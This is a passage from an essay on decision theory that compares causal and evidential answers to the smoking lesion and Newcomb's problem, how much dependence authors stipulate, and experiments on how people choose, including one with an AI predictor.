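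### Whether this answers Egan

The reply answers Egan's argument that CDT recommends the act the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. But if Mary is confident that she would miss, CDT with her current beliefs recommends refraining. It recommends shooting only while she still thinks she would probably hit.

Egan, however, thinks that refraining is the only rational choice for Mary and Paul, while the causalist says that either act is permissible at the balance point. Armendt doubts the intuition behind Egan's verdict. In his view, people who think that Mary must refrain have followed her deliberation for only one step. If they went one step further, they would notice that leaning towards refraining is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, which makes shooting look better again.

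This is a reasonable answer for Susan. If she decides to smoke in the strong-arrow case, her probability of having the gene rises to 0.083, and she will think abstaining would have been better by 3.3. If she decides to abstain, the probability falls to about 0.001, and she will think smoking would have been better by 4.9. She will therefore have some reason to regret either choice, and more reason to regret abstaining. An evidentialist will still recommend abstaining, but foreseeable regret does not support that choice.

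Paul's case is harder for the causalist. Suppose his death is worth −100, a world without psychopaths is worth 10 and the present world is worth 0. His probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.01 if he doesn't. If he decided to press, he would then think not pressing was better by 94.5, whereas if he decided not to press, he would think pressing was better by only 8.9. CDT makes the acts equally good when he is about 9 percent confident that he will press. If he then breaks the tie by pressing, he has a 95 percent chance of dying. According to Armendt, Joyce suggests that loss aversion and the way the story frames the options may explain why people object to this. They may explain part of the objection, but Paul would regret pressing far more than not pressing even if the payoffs are taken at face value. The reply therefore seems to answer the charge that CDT's advice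 conflicts with the agent's own beliefs, but not the intuition that Paul must not press.

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT, and that if the familiar Newcomb problems do not already refute the theory, these don't either. In both kinds of problem, the right choice depends on whether to weight the states by their probabilities given the act. But a two-boxer who learns that the opaque box is empty still thinks she was right to take both boxes, whereas Paul, once he has decided to press, will not think that decision was right. A causalist who takes both boxes because of dominance could consistently agree with Egan about Paul.

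Other papers change the theories. *Egan and Agents* keeps a revised version of EDT and adds a test to identify problems where the usual conditional probabilities would mislead the agent. In those problems, the agent replaces these probabilities with fictional ones that are equal for both acts, so the act no longer counts as evidence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory and argues that the Murder Lesion is not a counterexample to it when correctly specified.

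Susan's case and Paul's may differ if we ask what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Susan's procedure does not affect whether she has the gene, so setting it to "smoke" leaves the gene's probability at 0.01, and she should smoke unless she has other evidence about herself. But being a psychopath may partly consist in deciding in certain ways. If so, Paul's procedure affects whether he is a psychopath, and therefore whether pressing the button would kill him. He then has a reason not to press besides the fact that pressing is evidence that he is a psychopath.

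### The effect of treatment on the treated

A commenter on the LessWrong post says that epidemiologists already have a way to deal with cases like Susan's. The *effect of treatment on the treated* is the average causal effect of smoking on natural smokers only, meaning the people who would smoke if left alone:

E[C(smoke) | natural smoker] − E[C(abstain) | natural smoker].

Here C(smoke) is whether a person would get cancer if made to smoke, C(abstain) is whether she would get it if made to abstain, and E is the average.

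In the strong-arrow case, natural smokers have a cancer risk of 0.083 if they smoke and zero if someone stops them, so smoking raises their risk by 0.083. Making natural abstainers smoke raises their risk by only about 0.001. The average effect over the whole population is 0.01, the figure CDT used. According to the commenter, epidemiologists usually care more about the effect on the treated, because how people naturally act is evidence about what an intervention would do to them. The commenter argues that CDT goes wrong here by "leaving info on the table", not by basing decisions on causation.

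Unlike the evidential dependence, the effect on the treated is zero in the ordinary smoking lesion. Natural smokers in this case get cancer more often, but stopping them from smoking would not lower their risk. A rule on which natural smokers compare this effect with the pleasure of smoking would recommend smoking in the ordinary case and abstaining in the strong-arrow case, as Egan wants.

The commenter also thinks that EDT gets Susan's case right only because of the particular numbers used. Abstainers in the population never get cancer, and natural smokers would never get it either if someone stopped them from smoking, so the observed cancer rate among abstainers happens to be the right comparison. Suppose instead that half of the people with the gene get cancer even if they abstain. Stopping natural smokers would then reduce their risk by about 0.042, from 0.083 to 0.042. This is below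 the threshold of 0.05, so they should smoke. EDT still recommends abstaining, because it subtracts the risk among actual abstainers, which is only about 0.0006, and so counts cancers that abstaining would not have prevented.

The cancer rate among people who smoke is easy to observe, but the rate the same people would have had if they had abstained is not, and estimating it may require untestable assumptions. Susan also has to know which group she is in, and "natural smoker" can mean two things. If it means someone who will in fact smoke, then under the rule, people who are going to smoke should abstain and people who are going to abstain should smoke. This is the same instability as before, because following the rule would change which group she is in.

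If it means someone with an urge to smoke, which she can notice before choosing, the difficulty disappears. Another commenter suggests adding a node for the urge to the graph. Suppose the gene influences smoking only through this urge, and the urge has the probabilities of the strong-arrow case. Before she decides, a causalist who feels the urge already has a probability of 0.083 of having the gene, so she concludes on ordinary causal grounds that she should abstain. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene, so this advice is stable, and EDT gives the same advice. The tickle defence uses the same self-knowledge as a reason to ignore the correlation in the ordinary lesion, but here the agent uses it to judge how dangerous smoking would be for her.

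### Personal decision theory

Sjölander goes further in tailoring the choice to the agent. He objects that under CDT, as usually defined, each agent should choose the act that is best on average in her population, although she presumably cares about what it would do for *her*. Under his *personal decision theory*, she should choose the act that would give her the highest utility, given everything that distinguishes her from other people. He models an agent as a particular combination of all the background factors that determine her genes, behaviour and health.

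With correct self-knowledge, people with the gene abstain and everyone else smokes. The table compares the average result of each policy in the strong-arrow population, assuming everyone follows it.

| Who smokes | Policy | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | EDT | 0.00 |
| Everyone | CDT with the base rate | 4.00 |
| Only people without an urge to smoke | CDT with knowledge of the urge | 4.36 |
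| Only people without the gene | Personal decision theory | 4.95 |

CDT does better than EDT here, even though EDT gives the advice Egan's intuition favours. A policy that made everyone smoke would give cancer to the 1 percent with the gene and a little pleasure to everyone else, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the gene. Sjölander also observes that if the gene does not affect people's beliefs or which theory they follow, it can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. The smoking rates of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore partly describe people who choose in some other way, and Susan needs a reason to think these rates apply to someone who calculates expected values.

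Personal decision theory has the greatest advantage when an act helps some people and harms others. In one of Sjölander's examples, some people are better off smoking and the rest are better off abstaining. The better choice gives a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. If smoking is better for 60 percent of people, everyone who follows CDT smokes and their average utility is 0.6, while everyone who follows personal decision theory gets 1. He proves that no theory does better on average, provided that people's beliefs are correct and that a decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. The condition about acts fails in his version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can respond to the theory itself.

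The condition about beliefs is far more demanding for personal decision theory than for the other two. An evidentialist needs to know the average utility of people who smoke and of people who abstain, and a causalist needs to know what the averages would be if everyone smoked or everyone abstained. Under personal decision theory, each agent must know exactly what would happen to her under either act. Susan would therefore have to know whether she has the gene. But if she knows that, the strength of its influence on her behaviour is irrelevant, and she no longer faces Egan's problem. If she can't know it, she needs to estimate the probability that she has the gene and decide whether her inclination to smoke should change that estimate.

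## How strong a dependence the two problems assume

Most of the numbers in the examples so far are illustrative. The usual statements of the two problems include fewer figures, and authors disagree about how strong the connection has to be.

### What authors stipulate about the predictor

Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor and thinks the prediction is almost certainly correct. Nozick called this near-certainty crucial and expected everyone to take both boxes against a predictor who was right only 60 percent of the time. Newcomb may have pictured a similarly reliable predictor. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

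Later authors mostly assume a less reliable predictor than Nozick did. Neal finds that Gallow, Arntzenius and Ahmed all use one who is right 90 percent of the time, while Ahmed and Price use 95 percent. Ahmed calls his 90 percent predictor "highly accurate" and elsewhere writes that the predictor has "almost always" been right. This language is similar to Nozick's, but Ahmed's condition is weaker, because a predictor who is wrong about one person in ten is not almost certain to be right.

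Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a Newcomb problem requires only a modestly accurate predictor, because evidential and causal reasoning already conflict when the predictor is slightly better than chance (accuracy above 0.5005 with the usual payoffs). He therefore treated each prisoner as a rough predictor of the other, even though real prisoners are not very good predictors.

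Lewis and Nozick could both be right, since Lewis was describing where the theories conflict and Nozick was guessing where people would disagree. When the predictor is 60 percent accurate, the evidential dependence is 0.2, 200 times what EDT needs to recommend taking one box. If everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy, people who take one box against a near-perfect predictor are probably not weighing the evidence as EDT does. Neal disagrees with Nozick's guess, and thinks it is best not to assume extreme reliability if we want Newcomb's problem to teach us anything about practical decisions.

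Levi's objection applies to many of these stipulations, because a single accuracy figure or a track record may not determine the two conditional probabilities that EDT needs. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* uses 67 earlier cases to specify how good the predictor is. Even if he was right every time, a predictor who errs in 4 percent of cases has about a 6 percent chance of such a run. And if nearly all 67 players made the same choice, the run provides little evidence of how well he predicts the other choice.

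The version in Leslie (1991) does better. The narrator has already faced the boxes 20,000 times, choosing at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. If he made each choice about half the time, the predictor's error rate is unlikely to exceed 0.03 percent for either act. The record is also entirely about him, so he can hardly think he is an exception to it. The most direct wording is in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), where Shafir and Tversky told participants how often one-boxers and two-boxers had each found the larger prize. Subtracting one figure from the other gives an evidential dependence of 0.75.

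Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. According to Neal, they think the problem has two interpretations, and on one of them the prediction and the choice are statistically independent. He objects that this interpretation discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. His objection seems right, because if the choice and the prediction were independent, the evidential dependence would be zero and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes.

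### What authors stipulate about the gene

Statements of the smoking lesion are vaguer, and many give no number. Ahmed stipulates a strong but imperfect correlation between smoking and cancer. In the variant based on Egan's paper, the gene is rare and smoking harms only the people who have it. The table lists these stipulations with others from earlier sections.

| Source | What it specifies | Evidential dependence |
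|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Prediction almost certainly correct | Close to 1, but no figure |
| Ahmed, Gallow, Arntzenius | Predictor right 90% of the time | 0.80, if equally accurate about both acts |
| Ahmed and Price | Predictor right 95% of the time | 0.90, on the same condition |
| Shafir and Tversky | Larger prize for 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers | 0.75 |
| Ahmed, smoking | Strong but imperfect correlation | No figure |
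| Egan, smoking | Rare gene | No figure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, smoking | Cancer risk of 0.99 with the lesion and 0.01 without | Not fixed without the lesion rates among smokers and abstainers |
| Cavalcanti, smoking | Cancer risk of about 0.20 for smokers and 0.02 for others | 0.18 |
| Jeffrey, smoking | Cancer risk of 0.093 for those who continue and 0.025 for those who quit | 0.07 |

Authors who give figures for smoking assume a far weaker dependence than in Newcomb's problem. Cavalcanti's 0.18 corresponds to a predictor who is right 59 percent of the time, slightly below the accuracy at which Nozick expected everyone to take both boxes. EDT still recommends abstaining, because cancer is so much worse than missing the pleasure of smoking. But someone who feels she should take one box and also smoke may be responding to the difference in strength as well as the difference between a predictor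 and a gene. To find out which difference affects her judgment, she would need to imagine both problems with the same dependence and the same stakes.

A rare gene also limits how strong the evidence can be. The smokers who carry the gene cannot outnumber its carriers, so

P(G | A) ≤ P(G) / P(A).

If one person in 1,000 has the gene and one in five smokes, at most 0.5 percent of smokers carry it. Even if every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does, the evidential dependence is at most 0.005. In the ordinary lesion, EDT would then recommend abstaining only if the agent's loss from cancer were more than 200 times her pleasure from smoking. A rare gene can therefore produce a strong correlation only if smoking is also rare.

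### What each kind of dependence has to be

On the standard reading, the causal dependence is zero in both problems, whatever accuracy or correlation an author stipulates.

For EDT and CDT to disagree, the evidential dependence must be large enough relative to the stakes, and it must remain so given what the agent knows about herself. With the usual amounts of money in Newcomb's problem, it must exceed 0.001, which is possible even with weak arrows. Suppose half the population has a disposition to take one box, and half takes one box. If the disposition raises the probabilities of one-boxing and of a full box by 0.032 each, the evidential dependence is 0.032 × 0.032, or just over 0.001. In a smoking lesion problem with a pleasure of 1 and a loss of 10, each arrow would need a strength of about 0.32.

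If a predictor is right 90 percent of the time about both acts, the evidential dependence is 0.8. If the common cause is a single trait that people either have or lack, and it screens off the act from the contents, this dependence is the product of two factors, neither of which can exceed 1. One factor is the strength of the arrow from the trait to the contents, so that strength must be at least 0.8.

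A predictor's high accuracy does not show that the agent's earlier state nearly forced her choice, because the arrow from the trait to the act can still be weak. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 10 take one box and 990 take both, and that 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 have the trait. A predictor who fills the box for exactly the people with the trait predicts 90 percent of each group correctly. Yet 9 of the 108 people with the trait take one box, compared with 1 of the 892 without it, so the arrow's strength is only about 0.08.

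Neither problem's standard statement specifies how much of the dependence runs through the agent's decision procedure. R = 0.9 is compatible with all of it running through the procedure or none of it, as in the example of the two equally accurate predictors. In the smoking lesion, people usually assume that none of it does, because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning, but a reported correlation alone does not establish this. Under the third view, Newcomb's problem therefore has no answer until someone specifies how the predictor works.

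### How people choose

Psychologists have studied how people reason about such cases. Their experiments can test a guess like Nozick's about what people would do, but they cannot show which choice is rational.

Some evidence suggests that people usually reason causally. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between act and outcome. For example, it mattered whether the act caused the benefit or merely shared a cause with it. In the other two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss faulty causal inferences, such as self-deception.

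Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had studied that exception. They asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that tolerance of cold after exercise shows which of two types of heart a person has, and that one type goes with a longer life. Half heard that the better heart raises tolerance after exercise, and half heard that it lowers tolerance. When the students repeated the test after exercising, 27 changed their times in the direction that indicated the better heart. Staying in the water for more or less time could not change their hearts, and most denied having tried to alter their results. Their behaviour produced good news, but it may not have been a considered choice of the kind EDT recommends.

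In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has often been the majority choice outside philosophy. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier counts. In 1974, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem said they would take one box, though they were not a random sample. In a 1979 controlled study by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In a more recent survey of philosophers, about 31 percent favoured one box and 40 percent favoured two.

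In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65 percent of the 40 participants took one box. They were given the problem after several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. With those amounts, EDT recommends taking one box if the dependence is above 0.08, far below the stated 0.75. *Thinking through uncertainty* interprets such choices as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something although they don't believe they can. In the prisoner's dilemmas, some people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, but defected once they knew, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. According to Neal, Shafir and Tversky suggest that uncertainty about the box may have a similar effect.

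Small changes in presentation can reverse which choice most people make. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments in which a machine had made two million predictions without a mistake. Participants could take a thousand dollars or refuse it, and refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused, but in the second only 31 of 92 did.

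The machine's record was the same in both experiments, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. The second experiment added a sentence saying that the machine used information collected before the show. It also asked participants about all four possible outcomes, while the first asked only about the two in which the machine was right. Participants were recruited from a different website, too. The paper favors the questions as the explanation, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and most people still took one box. It suggests that people treat an extremely strong correlation as causal until someone draws their attention to what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

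If so, high accuracy leads people to take one box by making the choice look like a cause. This would fit Nozick's expectation that opinions divide only when the predictor is almost certain to be right. The explanation is tentative because three things changed at once. Both experiments also excluded about 71 percent of recruits for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the results may not represent people in general.

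In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) measured how accurate people believed the predictor to be. In four studies with 1,305 participants, they described the predictor as an AI system but didn't say how reliable it was. In the studies with real money, one box held 1 dollar and the other held 3 dollars or nothing. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 45 percent took one box when the AI had supposedly made a prediction, and 42 percent did when they had first chatted with it. Only 15 percent did when a random generator had filled the box. On average, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent.

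The predictor's 62 percent accuracy is close to Nozick's 60 percent, and many people still took one box, although the stakes favoured two-boxing far more than his did. This supports Neal against Nozick, but it doesn't show that the one-boxers were following EDT. With prizes of 3 dollars and 1 dollar, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than 67 percent of the time. At 62 percent, the expected value of one-boxing is 1.86 dollars and that of two-boxing is 2.14 dollars.

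Naito and Shirado interpret one-boxing as evidential reasoning, but found that one-boxers and two-boxers held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The strength of the perceived evidence therefore does not seem to explain who took one box, although some people could have been above the threshold even if the average was not. Participants also estimated only how often the AI would match the choice they had made, while an EDT calculation also requires the figure for the other choice.

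In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds against an AI that, unknown to them, made the same prediction about each person in every round, so the contents of a participant's box never depended on her choice. Even so, 31 percent of those whose box was always empty took only that box in the last round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent only because people changed their behaviour.

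None of these experiments varied the stated accuracy alone, so they do not show how many people would switch to taking both boxes as R falls from 0.99 to 0.6. Neal expects that more people would take both boxes if they thought the predictor less accurate. The accuracy that a real predictor announces may therefore change how people behave, and so how well he can predict them. If he announces 70 percent, he might achieve only 65, and if he announces 65, he might achieve only 60. Neal thinks there is probably some accuracy above 50.05 percent that a predictor could both announce and achieve, but he regards this as an empirical question.
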